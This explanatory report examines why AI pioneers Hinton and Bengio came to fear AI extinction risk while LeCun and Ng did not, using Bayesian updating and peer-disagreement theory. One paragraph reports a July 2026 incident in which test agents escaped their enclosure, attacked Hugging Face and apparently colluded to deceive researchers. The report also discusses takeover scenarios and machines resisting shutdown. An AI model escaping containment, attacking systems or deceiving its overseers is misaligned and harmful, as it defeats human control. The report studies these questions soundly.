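# Why the same language models convinced some senior AI researchers, and not others, that AI could end humanity

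## The four researchers and what they saw in 2022 and 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are computer scientists whose work helped make neural networks the standard method of artificial intelligence (AI). All four were optimistic about the technology for most of their careers. In 2023, some months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then the more capable model GPT-4, Hinton and Bengio announced that they now thought AI might destroy humanity or take control away from it. LeCun and Ng had access to the same systems but did not reach that conclusion. By the autumn of 2026, AI had become far more capable, but none of the four had changed sides.

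Hinton and Bengio are the "converts" in this report because they changed their minds in public. LeCun and Ng are the "skeptics" because they reject the claim that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, though they don't deny that it can do harm. Neither label is a judgment about who is right.

### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network is a very long calculation that takes in text as numbers, applies many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs numbers. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers inside the calculation.

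The pieces of text, called tokens, are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written $p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. During training, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of human-written text, so the actual next token is always known. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

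Nobody writes facts or grammar into this procedure, but a model can't predict well without learning something that serves the same purpose. For example, a model will predict the last line of a worked sum better if it has seen that sum before, or if it can add. Among other things, the four men disagree about how much of the second kind of ability these models have and whether it deserves to be called understanding.

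To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Without further training, the model is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers add a second stage of training, first on examples of good answers and then on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, helped introduce the technique. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Hinton credits it with making the public release of chatbots possible and with giving OpenAI a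 huge advantage over Google.

Little of this was new to specialists when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Since 2020, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model that could already write fluent paragraphs. ChatGPT added the second stage of training, a conversational format and a free web page. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a million people had signed up within five days.

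GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and was the larger step in ability. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. The legal scholar Eric Martínez later argued that the top-tenth figure overstated GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 also invented references and failed some puzzles that a child could solve, so people could easily find examples to support either a high or a low opinion of its abilities.

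### Who the four are

Hinton, a British-Canadian professor at the University of Toronto, has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, including long periods when most of the field thought they were a dead end. In 1986 he helped popularize backpropagation, the method that training programs still use to work out which way to adjust each weight. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* traces today's language models to his 1986 proposal for predicting the next word in a sequence. When ChatGPT came out, he was also working part-time for Google. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

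Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded the AI institute now called Mila. In 2003 he and his colleagues published one of the first neural networks to predict words at a significant scale. In 2014 his group introduced attention, which lets a network work out which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one. Every GPT model relies on a version of it. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* describes him as the most cited computer scientist of all time. He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

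LeCun became known in the late 1980s at Bell Labs for networks that could read handwritten digits. Their design, the convolutional network, later became the basis of image recognition. In 2022 and 2023 he was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He has since left Meta and founded his own company, AMI Labs.

Ng is younger and better known as a builder and teacher. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, in 2011, and then the online course company Coursera. He later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. By 2023 he was running DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI, and investing in AI start-ups. Many working engineers learned machine learning from his lectures.

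Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The split therefore can't be explained by one side not understanding the technology. LeCun nonetheless offered a version of that explanation in 2023. A writer who goes by jai, in a video script on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him calling it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely those who build AI models. Hinton and Bengio are both exceptions, though the word "rarely" allows for some.

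The skeptics did not doubt neural networks in general. According to a 2023 article on the technology news site VentureBeat, LeCun and Hinton were both still defending deep learning in 2022 against critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said it had hit a wall.

### Spring 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed, as did Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. LeCun and Ng did not, and on 7 April they held an online broadcast to explain why they thought the pause was a bad idea. Hinton, who was still at Google, didn't sign either. He later told The New York Times that he had not wanted to publicly criticize Google or other companies until he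 had quit.

He quit at the start of May, and said that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, who had signed the earlier document, and Hinton, who had not, headed the list of signatories. The heads of the three leading laboratories also signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The skeptics, LeCun and Ng, signed neither document.

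In the autumn the four began arguing with one another directly. Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in a paper that urged companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to bring on strict regulation, and Hinton answered him on social media. They seem to have stayed on good terms. VentureBeat reported that Ng posted a photograph of himself at the party for Hinton's departure from Google, and that LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio.

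### What each of them claims

Three terms recur in this dispute. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Human-level AI is AI that is about as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks. None of the four researchers thought GPT-4 was human-level AI or superintelligence, but they disagreed about what it implied for later systems.

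The two halves of the first definition are easy to confuse. Hinton's best-known estimate is 10 to 20%. The 2025 CBS News report on him gives this as the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) gives it as the chance, as he put it in December 2024, that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. People could lose control and survive, so these are different claims, and the number is ambiguous when quoted without the outcome it refers to. Bengio treats extinction as the most severe in a range of outcomes. In The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, from September 2026, he calls the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and adds that an attack that merely shut down a banking system would still be very serious.

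Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). That is at least a million times smaller than the extinction version of Hinton's estimate, even though it covers more than three times as many years. People who weigh the same considerations a little differently might end up a factor of two or five apart, but a gap of a million suggests that Ng thinks some step necessary for extinction won't happen. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (September 2026), he says he sees no plausible path from AI to extinction and expects AI to lower the overall risk by helping against threats such as asteroids.

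LeCun has been just as firm in his recent statements. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He repeated the point in Seoul eleven days later, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Ng made his latest comments at a conference in New Delhi in October, which NDTV Profit covered in *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

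| | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton (convert) | Agrees that AI "could figure out how to kill humans" and is not sure that anyone can solve the problem, in remarks that jai quotes | Finds it terrifying that AI might take control within 18 months, a warning of Christiano's that he passes on, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports (11 November) |
| Bengio (convert) | Warns of "rogue" AI that could endanger the human species, in a blog post that jai quotes | Tells CBS News that the world is racing towards huge dangers and that companies should stop building ever more capable systems (24 November) |
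| LeCun (skeptic) | Thinks that technology leaders who warn of existential risk are wrong and exaggerate it, though some are sincere, in a post that VentureBeat quotes | Calls an AI takeover science fiction and says present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 reports (12 October) |
| Ng (skeptic) | Fears "overhyped risks" such as extinction more than the risks themselves, because they could bring in rules that suppress open-source AI, in a newsletter that VentureBeat quotes | Calls the claim that AI could wipe out humanity "ridiculous" and the real problems engineering problems, as NDTV Profit reports (October) |

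If anything, the two sides have moved further apart. Bengio says he now thinks things could go wrong sooner than he used to expect. LeCun's view of the risk has not changed, but he has become harsher about the people who warn of it. In 2023 he said that "lying" was a big word and that he hadn't used it. In a post of 22 November 2026, reproduced in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accuses Amodei of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw freely downloadable models.

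The four researchers divided over an incident in July 2026 much as they had over earlier evidence. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke out of their enclosure and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was one of the events that moved Bengio's dates forward. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton stressed that the agents had worked together and conspired to deceive the researchers. LeCun blamed leaky, badly designed enclosures and said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. Ng also saw ordinary faults for engineers to fix.

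### How far the evidence was the same

In 2023 all four could use ChatGPT and GPT-4 and read the same published research, much of which they or their students had written. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, design or training data, so all four, like other researchers outside the company, had to judge it mostly by what it wrote.

Their evidence differed in other respects, most obviously in their access to models that the public couldn't use. Hinton worked at Google, which announced its large language model PaLM in April 2022 and kept it from the public for almost a year. LeCun also worked at a company that trained large models. Bengio and Ng, as far as anyone has said publicly, had no such position and first encountered GPT-4 at about the same time as everybody else. Each pair therefore included one convert and one skeptic. Access may have shaped what Hinton in particular came to think,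 but it can't by itself explain the split.

Time spent on the AI safety literature is harder to judge. The converts have clearly spent more time on it since 2023, Bengio most of all, since he turned his whole research program towards safety. He told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and had been too focused on the good side of his work. But some of that reading must be a result of his worry, because people read up on what already troubles them.

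The skeptics had also heard the arguments. In 2019 LeCun publicly debated Russell and Bengio on Facebook over whether a capable machine would come to resist being switched off. Ng had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars as early as 2015, and in 2023 he sought out people who took the danger seriously and asked them to explain it. Nobody has measured how much time any of the four spent on the subject before making up his mind, so differences in their reading may still be part of the explanation. They would have to be differences in depth, since LeCun had heard at least one of the central arguments from Russell more than three years before ChatGPT.

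## How the same evidence can support different conclusions

Two people who watch the same chatbot answer the same questions can both reason correctly and still form very different opinions about where AI is heading. This happens when they disagree beforehand about what the chatbot's success would mean.

### Updating on evidence

In Bayesian reasoning, which takes its name from the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, a belief is a probability between 0 and 1, and evidence changes it by a fixed rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If H is the claim and E is the observation, then

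$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the observation. The first term on the right is the prior odds, or the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. An observation that was equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however striking it is.

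Suppose A and B both start at 10% for the claim that developers will reach human-level AI within 20 years by using the same kind of network with more data and computing power. (All the numbers for A and B are invented.) Both then encounter a fluent chatbot. A thinks fluent chatbots are 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so A's odds go from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of 53%. B thinks enough text and computing power would produce fluent chatbots almost regardless of whether the claim is true, and so considers them only 1.2 times as likely if it is. B's odds go from 1/9 to 1.2/9, a probability of 12%.

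Both researchers did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how often a method that falls far short of human-level AI would still produce fluent text. Nobody can determine that frequency by observing the chatbot, because it depends on a theory of what fluency requires.

More evidence often brings people closer together when they start from different priors but agree on the likelihoods. When they disagree on the likelihoods, as A and B do, it can drive them apart for a long time. After three independent observations with the same ratios as before, A is at 99% and B is at 16%. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave two Bayesians with a substantial disagreement that no amount of evidence removes. So it isn't strange in itself that four years of progress in AI failed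 to reconcile the converts and the skeptics.

### From human-level AI to catastrophe

Human-level AI is not a catastrophe in itself. For AI to take over, the systems must also have dangerous goals, and people must fail to control them. The probability of all three together is a product:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(H) \times P(G \mid H) \times P(F \mid H, G)$$

Here G stands for dangerous goals and F for failed control. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

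| (invented numbers) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by scaling, before the chatbots | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio for fluent chatbots | 10 | 1.2 |
| Human-level AI by scaling, after the chatbots | 53% | 12% |
| Dangerous goals, given human-level AI | 50% | 10% |
| Failed control, given both | 40% | 5% |
| All three | 10.5% | 0.06% |

A's result is roughly 180 times B's. Their disagreement about the chatbots accounts for a factor of only 4.5, compared with 5 for goals and 8 for control. If B agreed with A about the chatbots but nothing else, B's result would rise to 0.26%, still 40 times lower than A's.

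The same chatbots also had very different effects on the two of them. A's estimate of a takeover rose from 2% to 10.5%, which might well feel like a conversion, while B's rose by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who already accepts the steps about goals and control, but thinks human-level AI is remote, has reason to raise their estimate a lot after seeing a surprisingly good chatbot. Bengio's account of himself at least partly fits this description. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he had understood Stuart Russell's 2019 argument about misaligned goals intellectually, but had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries. LeCun had argued against Russell in 2019. If he still thought that dangerous goals were very unlikely, even a large surprise about the speed of progress would have moved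 his final estimate very little.

Bengio reached his estimate in a similar way. In July 2023 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. He combined these with some other inputs. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes his result as "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." That page is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone. Bengio's figure includes deliberate misuse, so it covers more than A's.

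The reliability of a probability calculated this way depends on how the problem was divided into steps. Every extra step with a probability below 100% makes the result smaller, so a person can reach a tiny number by listing many steps and forgetting that success at one often makes the next more likely. Leaving out routes to disaster, such as misuse, also makes the result too small. One observation can also bear on several steps, as with the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which is potential evidence about goals and control as well as the speed of progress.

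### Bengio's comparison with fitted models

In August 2023, Bengio offered an explanation of the disagreement from machine learning. Maximum-likelihood training picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. He pointed out that two models trained this way on the same data may still disagree strongly where "epistemic uncertainty" is large. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data, unlike the randomness of a coin toss.

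The line $y = x$ passes through the three data points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). So does the curve $y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$, because the added product is zero at each point. At $x = 10$, the line gives 10 and the curve gives 514. A person can prefer the line because it is simpler, but that preference doesn't come from the three points.

As Bengio writes, nobody has experience with machines more capable than people, so researchers have no statistics on what is safe. Hinton and LeCun can each have a theory that fits everything GPT-4 did and still expect its distant successors to behave in opposite ways.

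Bengio's remedy is to do as a Bayesian would and keep every model that is consistent with facts and logic, instead of choosing one. Each model gets a weight, and their predictions are averaged. He concludes that this approach rules out both certainty of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction. He acknowledges that he may be biased too.

This is good advice against overconfidence, but it can't settle the disagreement, because people still have to choose the weights. Someone who gives the line 99% of the weight will predict about 15 at $x = 10$, and someone who gives it half will predict 262. Both have followed the procedure, though it does rule out predicting exactly 10 while admitting that the curve might be right.

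### When equals disagree

Each of the four researchers also has the opinions of the other three as evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about it. Philosophers have written extensively about what peers should do when they find that they disagree.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

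The proof starts with M, the most specific thing that is common knowledge between the two. M leaves open various possibilities for what the first person has privately learned. Her probability for the event must be $q_1$ under every one of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M alone is an average over these possibilities, so it is also $q_1$. The same argument for the second person shows that the probability given M is $q_2$. Because they share a prior, they have the same probability given M, so $q_1 = q_2$.

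Real researchers don't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. The theorem requires a common prior, which means agreeing in advance on the probability of every hypothesis and of every possible observation under each one. A and B both started at 10%, but they didn't have a common prior because they disagreed about how probable fluent chatbots were if the claim was false. The theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other is reasoning correctly, so someone who suspects a colleague of wishful thinking or panic has no reason to expect agreement.

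In 2007, Adam Elga and David Christensen each defended a rule for peers that doesn't need a common prior. Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident in her own answer. Each should give the two answers about the same credence until somebody checks. Elga argues that a person who always favored her own side in such disputes could eventually conclude that she was the better judge, which would be unreasonable when nobody had checked who was right.

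Thomas Kelly argued against the rule that disagreeing peers should move toward each other's views in a 2005 paper. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, but one has reasoned from it well and the other badly. The rule tells both to end up with the same view, regardless of who reasoned well. Kelly thinks the one with the better reasons may keep their original view. In 2010 he softened this position somewhat, arguing that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but that it must be weighed together with the original evidence and can't replace it. This is difficult to apply because both sides usually think they have the better reasons.

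How much Hinton and LeCun should be swayed by each other's disagreement depends largely on whether they count as peers on this question. Elga himself says that people on opposite sides of a tangled issue often don't regard each other as peers, because they also disagree about many related matters. LeCun may consider Hinton his equal on how to train a neural network and still think him unreliable about what language models understand. Christensen, however, wants people to judge one another's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed reasoning. By that standard, neither man can rate the other as less reliable merely because he thinks the other is wrong about language models. They would have to compare things like their scientific records, which are close, so Christensen's standard gives both of them a reason to be less sure.

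*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, takes a position closer to Kelly's. It advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves and to treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. It also argues that such a deep split among experts is a sign of an immature field. That seems right, but an immature field is also a poor basis for the book's near-certainty that superintelligence would be fatal.

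### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has followed something like Elga and Christensen's advice. In a question-and-answer session published on 27 June 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, he said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50%," but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put the plausible figure at "sort of 10 to 20%."

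The higher number therefore better reflects what Hinton concludes from his own reasons, while his familiar 10 to 20% is already adjusted toward the views of people who disagree with him. Neither number is a measurement, and in September 2026 he called the public figure more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He told the BBC that month that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, though he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. He gives numbers partly to get people's attention. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk."

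An estimate of the risk also depends on what people do about the danger. Hinton explains in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* that his number equally represents the likelihood that things will go well if people do the right thing. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single probabilities for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think disaster is unavoidable, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't bother.

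People who give all four men's estimates equal weight can still reach different combined figures, depending on how they average them. The estimates are Hinton's private 50%, Bengio's 20% from 2023, the figure of below 0.01% that LeCun had given by 2024, and Ng's one in 10 million. They refer to somewhat different outcomes and periods, so any average is rough. The ordinary average is 17.5%, which is within Hinton's public range. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another standard method, gives about 0.13%. The results differ because the ordinary average depends almost entirely on the highest estimates, while a single extremely low estimate can greatly reduce the log-odds average.

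Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is hard to reconcile with an ordinary average that gives the converts' estimates any weight. If he thought there was even a 1% chance that Hinton's 10% was right, his own estimate would have to be at least 0.1%, or 10,000 times the one he gave. To stay at one in 10 million, he would have to put the chance that Hinton is right at no more than about one in a million. Ng may not have meant the figure so literally.

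## What Hinton and Bengio say changed their minds

People who say they have changed their minds may have learned new facts, begun to take seriously an argument they had known for years, or become ready to act on or publicly state something they already believed. Hinton and Bengio each describe a mixture of these. The proportions matter for explaining why researchers disagreed, because LeCun and Ng could see the same new facts about ChatGPT and GPT-4 but had no reason to share a colleague's new feeling about an old argument.

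### Hinton's argument from digital computers

For most of his career, Hinton thought artificial networks were inferior to brains. According to the New Statesman, he didn't believe that backpropagation on a computer could surpass a brain that had evolved over millions of years. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he says he spent 50 years thinking that networks would get better if researchers could make them more like the brain.

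That was still his aim in his last years at Google. Large language models need megawatts of power, while a brain needs about 30 watts. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes Hinton's attempt to approach the brain's efficiency with chips that would store each weight as a physical property of the hardware instead of a number in memory. Nobody could copy the weights from one such chip to another, so whatever a chip had learned would be lost with it. Hinton called the approach "mortal computing" and was still presenting it as promising in a December 2022 paper. He says that working on it made him realize how much a network would give up by not being digital.

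A digital network can learn in many places at once. Suppose $N$ copies of a model start with the same weights $w$, and each reads a different batch of text. Copy $i$ calculates a gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers showing how the penalty on its own batch would change if each weight changed slightly. The copies then average their lists, and all of them make the same adjustment:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

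The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so every copy ends up with the same weights it would have had if it had processed all $N$ batches before taking the step. The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process with new text. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton told the BBC it was as if there were 10,000 people, and whenever one of them learned something, they all knew it. In one day, 10,000 copies can process as much text as one copy could in 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

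People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton explains in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that a list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be no use to anybody else. People have to talk instead, which he regards as a very slow kind of training. The listener hears a sentence and tries to adjust their brain so that they might have said it.

Bengio cites a figure of 39 bits per second for speech. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. To send them at the speed of speech would take

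$$\frac{10^{12} \times 16}{39} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 13{,}000 \text{ years}$$

A data-center connection that carries 400 billion bits per second could do it in 40 seconds.

This comparison exaggerates the human disadvantage. A sentence can convey a great deal to someone who already knows most of what it takes to understand it, and a book can reach a million readers. Once there are enough copies of a model to make the average of their gradients accurate, extra copies hardly improve it. The copies also pool what they learn only while developers are training them. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. That wasn't true of the chatbots people were using in 2023. ChatGPT's weights, for example, didn't change when people talked to it.

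The advantage is real even with these corrections, but researchers knew about it before 2023. In 2012 a Google team that included Ng published a system for training many copies of a network on different parts of the data and combining their updates. Specialists had used versions of the method ever since. It became more important to Hinton when he compared it with the brainlike hardware he was trying to build. Ng, who had helped develop the method, did not draw Hinton's conclusion from it.

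### What Hinton saw in the chatbots

Hinton was also impressed by what the models could do. In 2023 interviews, he mentioned that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Rothman describes a similar experiment with ChatGPT. Hinton had replied to a Fox News interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron," and he asked ChatGPT to explain the sentence. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron," it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

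Hinton was astonished. He had made up the pun with the space himself, so the model's training text probably didn't contain an explanation of it. But the model needed a hint to get the second meaning, and one joke can't show how often it would succeed with others.

Hinton also estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that it might therefore have a much better learning algorithm than the brain does.

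That is possible, but Hinton was right to say only "maybe." GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may be why it knows more, even if it learned less from each page. There is also no agreed unit for measuring knowledge, and much of the brain is used for seeing and moving.

All this changed how soon Hinton expected machines to overtake people. He told The New York Times that he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*). In a tweet quoted by The Next Web (2023), he gave a new estimate of "five to 20 years but without much confidence" and added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

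Hinton's forecasts deserve some caution. In 2016 he said that within five years AI would be much better than doctors at interpreting medical images, and in the Digital Watch interview he admits that this was wrong. He also came to believe that he had been underestimating AI in general.

### Hinton before 2023

Hinton had doubts about controlling advanced AI long before he became publicly associated with them. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports a conversation at a Royal Society conference in London between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had recently written a book about the danger of superintelligence. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and belonged to "the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorize people.

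Hinton's pessimism in that exchange was about misuse. But when the reporter then asked whether people could control an AI, he compared it to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has prepared her for it, but less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. Gardels reports that Hinton made almost the same point at Oxford in 2024, saying that people would probably be unable to stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control.

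So by the time ChatGPT appeared, Hinton had believed for at least seven years that a much smarter machine would be hard to control, while also believing that such a machine was more than half a century away. Like the invented researcher A, he needed only a surprise about the pace of progress to become much more worried.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a January 2017 blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also names Hinton. MIRI is a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since long before most computer scientists discussed it. The post lists ten researchers, including Hinton and Stuart Russell, to show that concern about advanced AI was not confined to cranks. Bengio, LeCun and Ng are not on the list. The post doesn't quote Hinton or explain what he had said to be included, and MIRI had an interest in finding respectable names. The list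 is weak evidence on its own, though it fits what he told The New Yorker.

The year 2070, which he gave in his 2015 remarks, was 47 years away in 2023, which roughly fits his recollection of "30 to 50 years or even longer." Rothman told WNYC Studios that Hinton had once thought it might take 100 years, but he was talking about decades as far back as the 1980s.

Hinton's willingness to act changed more than his opinion about control did. When Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected governments to abuse it, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet," echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. By May 2023 he had stopped giving that answer, according to The New York Times. He says he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023, and that in March other people who were frightened encouraged him to go public. He then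 left Google, though he points out that he was 75 and had planned to retire then anyway. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) interviewed him just as the news of his departure came out, and Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months.

### Bengio's account

Bengio published his own account in August 2023. It begins with Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he read in draft before its publication in 2019. He accepted its argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course, and he expected a positive outcome with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

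He lists the reasons he then had for not worrying, which he says were still common among AI researchers. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought nobody could yet design safety measures for a system so far in the future, because it would probably work differently from existing ones.

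All four reasons depend on human-level AI being far off. If it might arrive in ten years, by methods much like the present ones, then people can't count on a long period of safe benefits first or justify postponing safety research. Bengio could therefore lose most of his reassurance at once by changing his mind about how soon it might arrive.

Bengio changed his mind over several months. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found unusual questions that made it incoherent. He concluded that it was still far from the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, which he had spent almost a decade trying to bring to neural networks. Within a month or two, however, he grew increasingly impressed by how well ChatGPT performed overall. He had not expected its mastery of language.

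GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training, or more and better data. He couldn't verify this from outside the company. If he was right, it was evidence against some of his own papers, which had argued that neural networks lacked particular ingredients for deliberate reasoning.

He also had a reason unrelated to GPT-4. For more than two years, he had been working on a new way to train large networks that he thought might supply the missing reasoning. He could now imagine closing the gap either by building bigger versions of existing models or by adding something like his own method. People outside his group had less reason to count on the second approach, so his evidence about AI timelines was a little different from theirs.

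Bengio dropped his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" and now puts human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. TIME reported that he and Hinton separately estimated 5 to 20 years for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. They differed on how likely that range was. Bengio's figure leaves at most a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years or never happens. Hinton had little confidence in his estimate, and in another interview, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people within the next 20 years.

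| | Before 2023 | In 2023 | The 2023 range in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No sooner than 2070 (said in 2015); 30 to 50 years or longer (recalled in 2023) | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries (recalled in 2023) | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | 2028 to 2043 |

In April 2025 Hinton changed his range to 4 to 19 years. In calendar years that is 2029 to 2044, slightly later than his previous range, although PPC Land called the change a significant acceleration. He also said there was a good chance of superintelligence within 10 years, which was a bigger change.

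When Bengio signed the pause letter, he was as worried about people misusing AI as about the machines themselves. Language models had learned a great deal about society that bad actors might exploit, and anyone could cheaply retrain a harmless-looking model for a malicious purpose. A program called AutoGPT also showed how easily people could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. Bengio started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to control such an agent. He says this came after he had become alarmed about how soon advanced AI might arrive.

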